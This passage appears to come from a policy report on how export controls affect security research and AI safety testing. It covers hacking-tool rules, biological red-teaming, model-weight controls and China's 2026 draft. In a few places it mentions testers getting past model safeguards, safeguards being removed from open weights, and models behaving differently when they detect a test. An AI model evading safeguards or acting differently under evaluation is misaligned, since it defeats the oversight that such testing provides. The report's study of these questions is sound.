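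The other well-known case involved Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England. He studied ways to bypass EMET, a free Microsoft program that made flaws in other software harder to exploit, and developed an exploit that bypassed all its protections on a fully updated computer. In 2015 he published his dissertation without the pages that described his exploits. The headline of The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) attributes the omission to export law, but the article describes two causes.

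The university's ethics board would not let Willcox publish the exploits, because somebody might use them to attack a company. The export rules would have allowed open publication, but they affected the compromise he considered, which was to share the exploits only with responsible researchers and companies. Some people who knew EMET well worked outside Britain, and Willcox believed he would need a licence to send them anything. According to Threatpost, he asked the British tax authority, which enforces export controls, and it referred him to another department without answering his question. He decided to offer the code only to security consultancies in the United Kingdom.

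Willcox may have been more cautious than the law required. He told Threatpost that his concern came from the definition of intrusion software, but the Wassenaar entry did not control intrusion software itself. On Wolf's account, Willcox could arguably have sent the finished exploits abroad without a licence and needed one only to explain how to develop them. An undergraduate could easily have missed that distinction, and foreign experts would probably have wanted the explanation too. He therefore lost some expert feedback because of export control, and at least part of that loss looks like a chilling effect. The university, rather than Willcox, decided against open publication.

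Evidence from the Vancouver contest in March 2015 is more limited. The organisers warned entrants to check their local laws, but neither The Register nor Threatpost named anyone who dropped out as a result.

### The case for a control on spyware

Few critics of the US draft defended the spyware trade. Goodwin called the control's aim admirable, and members of both parties agreed at the joint U.S. House hearing where she testified on 12 January 2016. Even Privacy International, which had wanted restrictions, warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

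Export law is a reasonable way to restrict commercial spyware, because a company that sells a surveillance system to a police force knows its customer, and a licensing officer can ask how the customer will use the system. Van Diepen argued that a control shared by dozens of countries is harder to evade than one imposed by the United States alone, and that the United States could not expect others to keep their Wassenaar commitments if it ignored its own. Congress had also required the President, in the 2014 defence authorisation act, to develop a policy for controlling the spread of "cyber weapons".

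Critics replied that the worst buyers would find other suppliers. Representative Cedric Richmond raised the possibility that repressive governments would turn to the criminal underground, which ignores export law. Threatpost reported that Vupen, one of the companies Wolf had named, announced in November 2014 that it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which was not a Wassenaar member. Representative Michael McCaul suggested sanctions as a more direct way to punish abusers. These are good reasons not to rely only on export controls, but a licence requirement could still make it harder for a government to buy a finished system from a European company.

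Critics had a stronger argument about the wording. McGuire told Congress that a spy and a tester may use the same technology with different intentions, and that the State Department had repeatedly refused to discuss intent. A control based only on what the code could do would either cover the testers' tools or miss much of the spyware.

### The 2017 exemptions

Phyllis Schneck, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, agreed at the January hearing that the draft rule conflicted with the government's own cybersecurity efforts, according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). The month before, 125 members of Congress had written to the President's national security adviser about the draft. Wolf promised that BIS would not adopt the rule as proposed. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that the United States would try to remove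 the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list.

The other members would not agree even to narrower language that December, and the Americans tried again in 2017. Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who later commented on the Fable 5 case, joined the talks as technical experts. In December 2017 the members agreed to narrow the control on products to those for generating intrusion software, delivering it, or exercising "command and control" over it. They also agreed to exempt software that only installs updates with the owner's permission.

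More importantly for researchers, they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means giving necessary information about an attack to those responsible for dealing with it. The Polish researcher could therefore explain his exploit to VMware without a licence.

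The exemption does not obviously cover two researchers studying a technique with no flaw to fix. Willcox could have explained his methods to Microsoft, but might still have needed a licence to discuss them with an independent expert abroad. The exemption also covers only technology, so it did not help testing companies export controlled products. Moussouris, in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, called the result a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software remained.

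### Who can use the US licence exception

BIS took almost four more years to write the revised control into the EAR. Until then, American researchers did not have to comply with it, although the encryption rules already covered some testing products. BIS published *Information Security Controls* (2021) in October 2021. A later notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) delayed its start from January to 7 March 2022, and BIS made the last changes that May.

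The rule created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), a possible model for AI controls. Exporters can use it to send controlled security tools and technology to most countries without filing any paperwork with BIS. It also covers deemed exports, so most foreign researchers in the United States can work with these items.

ACE does not cover exports to the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and North Korea, or deemed exports to their nationals. It also excludes government users from a longer list of countries, including China, Russia and Bahrain. BIS defines government users broadly enough to include state-run research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan are also on the list, but BIS made some allowances for their police and incident response teams. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception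 for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022) explains that the final rule narrowed the allowances for government users in those three places.

Private users in China, Russia and certain other countries generally cannot receive controlled items under ACE either. BIS made exceptions for US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and medical institutions, and for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. An exporter may not use ACE for any destination if she knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

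Suppose the Boston evaluation group tested computer networks instead of AI models. The engineer could send a controlled tool to the tester in London. She could also show its source code to the Chinese student in their office, as long as the student was not acting for the Chinese government. But if the student went home to Beijing for the summer, the engineer would normally need a licence to send the tool there. For private researchers, ACE usually depends on location rather than nationality, so it disrupts a mixed-nationality team in one office much less than a nationality-based rule would.

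The condition about the owner's permission also addresses McGuire's objection. BIS kept the Wassenaar definition but made the exception depend on how the tool will be used. Exporters still have to judge that use themselves, as well as whether a recipient is acting for a government, and a mistake could put them in breach of the rules.

BIS expected the rule to produce about 170 new licence applications a year nationwide, while Google alone had predicted thousands under the 2015 draft. BIS reached its figure partly by applying rough percentages to trade data, but even ten times that figure would be below Google's estimate for itself. Much of the difference probably comes from the licence exception, which the 2015 draft lacked. BIS also allowed about half an hour for each application, whereas Microsoft had expected six to ten hours.

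### Mobile Pwn2Own after HP's withdrawal

The 2017 Mobile Pwn2Own contest offers some evidence of how research recovered. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced more than $500,000 in prizes for the November event. In *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, published on the first day, Childs (2017) expected the contest to be the largest mobile edition so far, with six groups of contestants.

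The exemptions cannot explain the contest's return, because it took place a month before the Wassenaar members agreed to them. By then HP had sold the Zero Day Initiative to the security company Trend Micro, which may have judged the legal risk differently. The organisers may also have learned how to work with Japan's rules. A contest with a corporate sponsor can pay for legal advice on such rules, whereas Willcox had to rely on his university and a government office that did not answer his question.

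## Biological red-teaming under existing technology controls

Controls on biological information were already in force when companies began testing AI models, and they can cover the tests. By contrast, American security researchers argued about the intrusion software control for years before they had to comply with it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that a company may break export law by checking whether its own model would help somebody make a biological weapon, even if all the testing takes place in the United States. They make this argument in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, a summary of their longer white paper.

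### How a test can become an export

The EAR control unpublished information about how to develop, produce or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The ITAR, the arms export rules that the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers, control information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Both sets of rules cover deemed exports, so if a British expert in a San Francisco office reads an answer containing controlled information on a colleague's screen, the release counts as an export to Britain.

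A biological evaluation team usually combines biologists and red-teamers. They ask the model short factual questions, set it long tasks that imitate the stages of making a weapon, and discuss plans with it to see whether it makes an attacker more capable. They also record how easily they get past its safeguards. Some tasks use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. Export law probably affects these tasks least, since the control lists are unlikely to cover information about a harmless organism, but the tasks also give less direct evidence of how dangerous the model is.

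Suppose the Boston group tests an unreleased model in this way. A controlled answer may be exported once when the tester in London receives it and again when the Chinese student grades the transcript. The company's foreign engineers would later need to see the answer to repair the safeguard that failed. Each step might need permission, possibly from two agencies. The prompts could also be controlled if they contain enough unpublished detail.

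Companies would lose a lot of expertise by excluding foreigners. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in how DNA manufacturers screen orders and helped to fix them. The team worked in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. The paper is good evidence that foreign experts matter, but it also shows that an international team could do and publish sensitive work under the existing rules.

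### How long permission takes

A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations within weeks. If a company allows three weeks for biological tests and applies for a licence on the first day, a licence that takes 30 days would arrive nine days after the testing period ends. The company could apply for licences for several experts at once, but if it needed all of them, it would have to wait for the slowest application.

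A company that plans ahead can avoid much of this delay. BIS and DDTC both grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a permanent employee may have to wait only once. The delay is worse for an outside expert brought in at short notice, or for a team whose model produces something the authorisation does not cover.

Nationality also makes a large difference. The EAR require no licence for sending certain biological technology to members of the Australia Group, a 43-member body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. Its members include Britain, Canada and the EU countries, where Bloomfield and colleagues say many of the best experts are based, so those experts could receive much of the information controlled under the EAR without a licence. China is not a member, so the student would usually need one.

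The ITAR are much stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. Most of the difficulty for experts from allied countries therefore comes from the ITAR, and how much they face depends on how often tests involve agents modified for military use, which the article does not estimate. Because a company cannot be sure beforehand what the model will produce, it may have to prepare for the ITAR even if the answers turn out to be harmless.

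### Delay, US-only teams or legal risk

A company without authorisation can postpone the release, keep foreign people out of the test, or go ahead and risk a penalty.

There is little public evidence that any company has postponed a release for this reason. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), complained to the White House about a "lengthy license approval process" for safety testing, but he did not name a model that had waited for a licence. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) had asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI, so companies had a reason to stress their burdens.

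Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) answered the same request on the same day for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*. They supported third-party biological testing and discussed its cost, companies' legal liability and the government's limited capacity to run tests, but did not mention export controls. This omission is weak evidence that licensing is not the main obstacle, since a policy centre may never have faced the problem that a company's lawyers see.

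There is better evidence for testing by US persons only. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, a notice for a job in San Francisco, is open only to US persons because the work "may require access" to information controlled under the EAR or ITAR. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. The researcher would design tests of dangerous abilities and be responsible for the tests' scientific validity. The news site Cyber Daily reported a salary of up to US$455,000, so OpenAI was limiting the pool of candidates for a job it valued highly. *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)*, a notice on the job board of the investor Khosla Ventures, has the same restriction (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

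Export law did not force OpenAI to impose this restriction. It could have hired a Canadian and applied for a multiyear authorisation. The restriction looks like the simplest way to avoid a violation, and it probably excludes some people who could lawfully have done much of the work. But the San Francisco job also covered other risks, including chemical and cyber ones, so biology may not have been the only reason for the restriction.

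OpenAI does not restrict all its biological testing jobs. Its listing for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, who would lead biological red-teaming and manage the programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, has no such restriction. The company may expect that person to see less of the controlled material, or may plan to sort out access after hiring.

A weaker hint comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which describes a study of an unreleased model. More than 2,000 people registered, and the organisers asked for their citizenship. They recorded it separately from the information they used to judge eligibility, so it is not clear that they turned anyone away because of it.

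Companies are unlikely to announce that they tested without a licence they needed. They do share sensitive biological work with foreigners. OpenAI, for example, gave Britain's AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards. That could have been lawful, since Britain belongs to the Australia Group, and License Exception GOV allows some transfers to foreign government agencies working with the United States or its allies on biodefence. OpenAI may also have held an authorisation.

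Even a team made up only of Americans faces some legal risk. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EAR also restrict what Americans do anywhere in the world. US persons may not knowingly provide a service that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. An American who gets a model to describe steps towards such a weapon might worry that she has broken this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as such a service, but they wanted BIS to confirm this. They warn that testers might drop such questions out of fear, which would probably mean giving up lawful work, but they do not name anyone who has done so.

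### Whether a model's answer can be controlled technology

Evaluators have much more to worry about if a model's answers can be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues, as Rozenshtein does, that they can be, because the rules define controlled information by what people can do with it, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The company that runs a closed model would then be the exporter, and it could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering, because those penalties do not require proof of fault.

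The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested this on public models from four US developers. Working with an expert who had classified items for DDTC, it found that every model gave information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to defeat safeguards. They did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate, and they did not disclose the categories, so readers cannot tell whether biology was one of them.

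However, models learn largely from public text, and published information is outside the EAR. If a model repeats a textbook, the exclusion should apply. Just Security accepts that many answers are like this, but argues that a model can also combine scattered facts into something that no single source contains. For example, 20 papers might each explain one step of an industrial process. A model could pick the six steps that matter, put them in order and explain how to get from one to the next. The steps are published, but the selection and the links between them may not be, and those may be what the reader was missing.

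Just Security adds that a reply to one user is not a publication, even if the model is open to everyone. This seems right, but it matters only when the answer contains something new, because a published fact remains published when repeated in private. The ITAR's exclusion is narrower than the EAR's, since it depends on particular channels such as bookshops and public libraries. A fact from a website might therefore be excluded from the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

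If this argument is correct, the controls hinder the most valuable tests the most. Evaluators measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what people could already get. The threshold study, for instance, compared its model with ordinary internet access. An answer that adds nothing to what is online is probably already published, so the team can share it. The answers that add the most are the most important findings, but they are also the least likely to qualify for the published exclusion.

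A typical classification takes hours of expert work, according to Just Security, and the result depends on who will receive the information. At two hours each, classifying 1,000 answers would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year for one person. A sensible team would instead classify whole groups of tasks, which would restrict many harmless answers along with the controlled ones.

The agencies had given no authoritative guidance on outputs when that article appeared. A later Just Security article, on the June 2026 order to Anthropic, described access to the company's models as previously free of export restrictions. Both articles could be right, because a model that anyone may use could still occasionally produce export-controlled information. But huge numbers of foreigners had been using American chatbots, and it would be odd for BIS to stay silent if it regarded some of their conversations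 as illegal exports. The argument is more convincing for a tester's transcript that contains detailed, new instructions about a listed agent, because the information already exists in writing and somebody is about to give it to a foreign colleague.

### What a red-team report can include

Researchers can publish much about a biological test without releasing anything that export law controls. Scores, experimental design and a general account of the model's weaknesses do not explain how to make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners used leading models with the safety classifiers switched off. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studies a similar question with computer-based tasks. One of its limitations is that company safeguards led some of the models to refuse requests, which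 affected the results of a virology test.

Developers also publish such results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an unreleased version of Beam gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The developer chose a pathogen that scientists had already studied and described, so that the trial would not require new biological research. This choice also makes it more likely that the underlying facts count as published.

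Authors usually remove the prompts and answers that contain operational detail. *BioDisclose* (2026), a set of biomedical safety tests, keeps the labels and overall results but allows sensitive prompts and responses to be redacted. Other researchers can then recompute the averages, but they cannot check the most important judgement, whether an answer labelled dangerous really was.

In the best-described case, the researchers and their lawyers decided what to remove. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) is a public set of questions for measuring a model's hazardous knowledge. Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team immediately deleted them. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with the ITAR and EAR. A company that supplies the model may also be able to demand cuts under its access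 terms.

The team would probably make most of these cuts without export law, because few biosecurity researchers want to publish dangerous instructions. The law affects what the team does with the deleted material more, because the exclusion for published information no longer covers it. If a foreign expert doubts the finding and asks to see a withheld answer, the team may need a licence to show it. Publishing can therefore be easier than discussing the material privately, as under the 2015 draft rule on hacking tools.

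Some people want stricter rules on publication. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* points out that the control list already includes dangerous pathogens, their genetic material and the technology for producing them. It argues that the Commerce Department can restrict access to some types of information, including through publication, more quickly than Congress or the courts could. That speed would be useful if somebody discovered a simple way to cause great harm, but restricting publication would probably also lead to lawsuits like Bernstein's.

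### Proposed remedies and the government's response

Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the controls. They argue that a company has good reason to test a model before release if it may be liable for its model's outputs to foreign users. They first ask BIS and DDTC to issue guidance on which licences suit evaluations, guarantee response times and state that honest testing does not breach the rules on US persons. They then propose a licence exception under the EAR and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organisations. Conditions might include screening staff, keeping records for the government and admitting foreigners only from low-risk countries, which could exclude the Chinese student in Boston.

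Lehane asked for a broader, general authorisation for safety work on CBRN and other sensitive subjects with vetted personnel, or confirmation that companies do not need one. His request was for US companies, so an independent evaluator would benefit only if the authorisation also covered organisations working with them. Under the exception for approved organisations, someone would have to approve them. The Johns Hopkins proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to accredit third-party biosecurity evaluators might help, though it was made with liability in mind.

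Companies can do some of this themselves. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence firms already use to record who may see controlled information and to train and monitor those people. OpenAI advertises a post, *Senior Manager, Export Controls*, that includes running such plans and pays at least $297,000, although most of the job concerns chips and other hardware. A small evaluation group would struggle to pay for similar expertise.

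By December 2026 neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published an exemption or guidance for biological evaluations. The government had meanwhile become more interested in seeing new models itself, through a voluntary review before release that HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes. Responsibility is also divided, because CAISI runs biological evaluations but does not issue export licences. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, replied that this work belonged to CAISI, according to S&P Global. Useful guidance would therefore probably need CAISI's expertise as well as the agreement of BIS and the State Department.

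## Rules on model weights: the US rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026

Controls on biological information affect an AI model only through what it writes, but two governments have also drawn up rules on models themselves. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of the most advanced models on its control list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. In October 2026 China proposed to ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. BIS never enforced the American rule and has since repealed it, and the Chinese list is still a draft, so neither offers much evidence of research that stopped. The two differ in how they treat open-weight models, on which most outside interpretability research depends.

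### What entry 4E091 covered

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for ability because developers generally get a better model by using more of it, and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

The rule includes a worked example of how to count training operations. Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token (a word or piece of a word) and four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs about 6ND operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56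 × 10^13), or 38 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model that had reached the threshold.

BIS would not have restricted open models, even those above the threshold, because 4E091 did not apply to published weights. It also did not apply to models made by further training a published one, unless the extra training passed a limit of at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the Boston group fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a billion tokens, which would be a lot for a safety experiment. That would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, so the group could do it almost 60,000 times before reaching the limit. It could send the altered model privately to its tester in London without a licence.

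A second exclusion exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a model when a better one is free. Each advance in open models, including Chinese ones, could therefore have released some American closed models from the control. Their developers could still have kept the weights secret, so outside researchers would not necessarily have gained anything.

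One technical note could have extended the controls to some tools of interpretability research. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the threshold. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. BIS presumably wanted to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers.

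A sparse autoencoder trains entirely on activations generated by the model under study. If an autoencoder qualified as an AI model, one trained on a controlled model would have had that model's 10^26 operations counted towards its own total, and researchers might have needed a licence to send it abroad, however small it was. They could have avoided the problem by publishing the autoencoder, if the company that owned the model agreed. BIS probably did not intend this result, but the wording allowed it.

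Activations seem to fall outside 4E091, since a model computes them for each input rather than learning them in training. A control that covered only the weights would therefore have let companies show foreign researchers a closed model's internal workings.

### Which countries and employees the US rule exempted

The US rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, but BIS created an exception for organisations headquartered in the United States or 18 other places: Britain, eleven other European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. These organisations could also receive weights at sites outside those places, except in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

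The exception required the facility storing the weights to meet security conditions. AISI or a large company could probably have met them, but a three-person evaluation group would have found it hard to run a secure data centre. The conditions might therefore have excluded more British researchers than the country list did.

Organisations headquartered anywhere else had to apply for a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of refusal. The list left out Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, among others. A Swiss university with excellent security would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese university.

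BIS treated foreign staff more generously. It waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees", whatever their nationality, if their employer had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 listed places. An AI company in San Francisco could have let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff open controlled weights in the office, and METR could have sent its own permanent foreign staff to examine them there. The waiver would have avoided much of the harm to companies' foreign staff that Rozenshtein expects from an export control on weights.

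The waiver would have helped academics less. Students on fellowships, visiting scholars and freelance testers may have no permanent employer that qualifies. They do much of the work in fields like interpretability. The Chinese student in the Boston group, for example, would probably still have needed a licence.

The control also applied to some models trained outside the United States, if their developers used advanced chips or servers covered by American export rules. A French company that trained a closed model on such chips might have needed to follow BIS's rules before sharing the weights with a Swiss university. BIS imposed no new limits on using a model through an API, whoever made it.

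### How BIS dropped the rule

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, under a new administration, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS also promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments about the rule's effects. The dispute was mainly about chips, and it is not evidence that the weight control led BIS to decide to rescind the rule.

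4E091 remained on the control list for the next 18 months, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Anyone who read the regulations without knowing about that promise would have found a worldwide licence requirement for model weights. Lawyers would have known about the promise, but a promise not to enforce a rule is weaker protection than repeal, as Daniel Bernstein had complained about the encryption rules. Morrison Foerster reports uncertainty in this period about whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that restated older guidance were still valid.

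The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed most of the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, but added no new control on weights. The Commerce Department had already tried a broader control in its June order to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) interprets that order as treating a model itself as the controlled item, rather than the model's weights or source code.

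No researcher appears to have said publicly that they gave up a project because of 4E091. Few had reason to give one up, because the entry excluded the open models that outsiders study, and the companies that held controlled weights rarely shared them. The entry would have done most of its harm to outside research later, if companies had wanted to share more.

### China's Announcement No. 48

Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*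 notes that several Chinese companies let developers download and customise their models' weights, which has helped the models spread abroad. Those companies would therefore lose foreign users under tighter controls. People in the industry reportedly warned regulators about such controls.

Announcement No. 48, of 16 October 2026, proposes a revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, and imposes a separate duty that applies sooner. CSET, which translates the catalogue, describes the ban as absolute and the restricted list as much longer, with the procedure for getting permission set out in other laws. The ministries of commerce and of science and technology asked for comments on the revision by 15 November. They do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

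The Chinese government would require exporters to register the listed technologies before export "in parallel" with the consultation, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that this duty covers specified exports while the final catalogue is pending. A company may therefore have to tell the government about an export now, even though the list that would restrict it is not yet law.

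Registering an export is much easier than getting a licence for it, as American programmers found with encryption code after January 2000. But a Chinese AI company depends on official goodwill in many other ways. If officials learn of a release beforehand and seem unhappy about it, the company may delay it without being ordered to, and foreign researchers would see only that a new model had not appeared.

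The revision would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that, across all sectors, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Few interpretability researchers outside China would expect to study these models or agents.

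The cyber provisions could affect more open models. EconoTimes reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A good general-purpose coding model can do some of both. Ordinary open models would be unaffected if the ministries meant only specialised hacking tools, but the strongest ones could be restricted, whatever their size, if the ministries meant any model with these abilities. The Wassenaar members had the same difficulty defining the scope of their controls on intrusion software.

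The draft would also reportedly restrict weights by size, using tests that include 10^26 training operations (the same figure as in the American rule) and 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test makes a large difference if a model has to meet only one of the tests, because Chinese developers often use mixture-of-experts designs, which have many parameters but use only a small share of them on each token.

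For example, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, counting only the parameters in use. That is only a thirtieth of the operations needed to meet the first test, while the model's total parameter count is a third of what the second test requires. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, half the number the second test requires, and its training used about as much computing power as DeepSeek-V3's.

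A model of the same design with 2 trillion parameters could meet the parameter test while falling far short of the computing test. If it used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9 per cent of the computing threshold. So if meeting either test is enough, the draft could soon restrict large open models that 4E091 would not have covered even if they were unpublished. If a model must meet both, the draft would restrict far fewer.

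Outsiders can easily check a newer model such as GLM-5.3 against the parameter test, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. But they usually have to estimate the number of training operations from what the developer discloses. That is getting harder because developers now use a lot of computing power in later stages of training and may not say how much.

### Whether China would allow new open releases

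Xinhua reports that the ministries would exempt AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This should cover the Chinese models that researchers have already downloaded. It is unclear whether the exemption would apply when a company first publishes a model, because the weights are private until the company uploads them.

The exemption for public-domain models could be read broadly to cover first releases, since publishing the weights puts them in the public domain. Under a narrower reading, it covers only models that were already public, and a company would need permission for the first release of any model on the restricted list. The choice between these readings hardly affects today's research, but it could determine which models interpretability researchers have available to study in two years.

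BIS had avoided this problem. It wrote in its explanation of the AI Diffusion Rule that companies could publish open weights without a licence, and the EAR's exclusion for published material already covered material on its way to publication.

Less than a week after the announcement, EconoTimes described GLM-5.3's weights as available to download, so the draft did not immediately halt open releases. But one release during a consultation is little evidence of what the final rule will do, especially since it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 meets any of its tests. Gradient Flow's judgement from July still seems fair. It advised readers to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would appear abroad immediately with downloadable weights, but doubted that Chinese open models were about to disappear.

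AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft covers deploying a model overseas if the model contains restricted technology, but not access through an API. People abroad could therefore still query a restricted model, but that would not be enough for interpretability research.

### A postdoc, a British group and a university server

Suppose a Chinese citizen without a green card has a two-year research post at an American university and studies how language models represent deception. If she works with Llama or a version of Qwen that is already public, neither rule restricts her work. Her university did not need a licence under 4E091 to give her access to published weights, and the Chinese draft is about technology leaving China, whereas her copy of Qwen is already outside the country.

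If an American company lent her laboratory unpublished weights above the threshold, her position under 4E091 would depend on whether her two-year university post made her a permanent regular employee, which the university's lawyers would have to decide. If it did, she could work with the weights on campus without a licence. She still could not take a copy on a visit to Beijing, because the licence exception did not cover China.

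The Chinese draft would affect her if she wanted something Alibaba had not published. Interpretability researchers sometimes study copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to see when an ability or internal feature appears. If the model were on the restricted list, Alibaba would probably need permission to send her those copies, and it might decide that applying was not worth the effort to help one foreign academic.

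Suppose a group in London downloads an open Chinese model and checks whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. 4E091 would not have controlled the weights, because they were published, even if the developer had trained the model on American chips. If the group stayed within the limit on extra training, it could have fine-tuned the model and shared the result with anyone.

Under the Chinese draft, the group could keep its copy but might be unable to repeat the study on the next version. The legal duty would fall on the Chinese developer, so the researchers in London would have no licence to apply for and perhaps no way to learn why the developer had not released the weights. They could still test the new version's behaviour through an API, but they could no longer examine its activations for any test awareness that its outputs did not reveal.

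An American university that hosts an open model for foreign users, as Northeastern does with the National Deep Inference Fabric, would have had little trouble with either rule. 4E091 did not cover published weights, and BIS had not restricted remote use. A Chinese model that was already public should also qualify for the draft's exemption.

The harder case is a service that hosts a closed model. Under 4E091, an American company could have put controlled weights on the university's server and let researchers abroad save activations, provided that their programs could not copy the weights. Researchers can already write programs that request either activations or weights, so the university would have had to block requests for weights and check that nobody could get around the block. This would have taken substantial engineering work, but it would have let a student in Zurich study a model whose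 weights BIS would probably not have let her university receive.

China's draft seems to leave less room for this. Putting a restricted model on an American server would count as an overseas deployment, so the Chinese developer would need permission before the first experiment. The developer could instead run a similar service from China and send activations abroad through an API. It is unclear whether the exclusion for APIs would cover activations as well as ordinary answers, and no major Chinese developer is known to offer foreign researchers such a service.

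### The security case and the supply of open models

BIS had good reasons to single out weights. A thief who steals only a model's code gains little, because the code is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, and producing the weights would still take thousands of advanced chips and months of training. With the weights, the thief has the whole model permanently and can send copies anywhere. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group, which would need only one successful theft.

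A company that keeps its weights secret can also refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else controls, and BIS pointed out that safeguards are easier to remove with access to the weights. Experiments by Arditi and colleagues and by Che, Casper and colleagues on open models support this argument.

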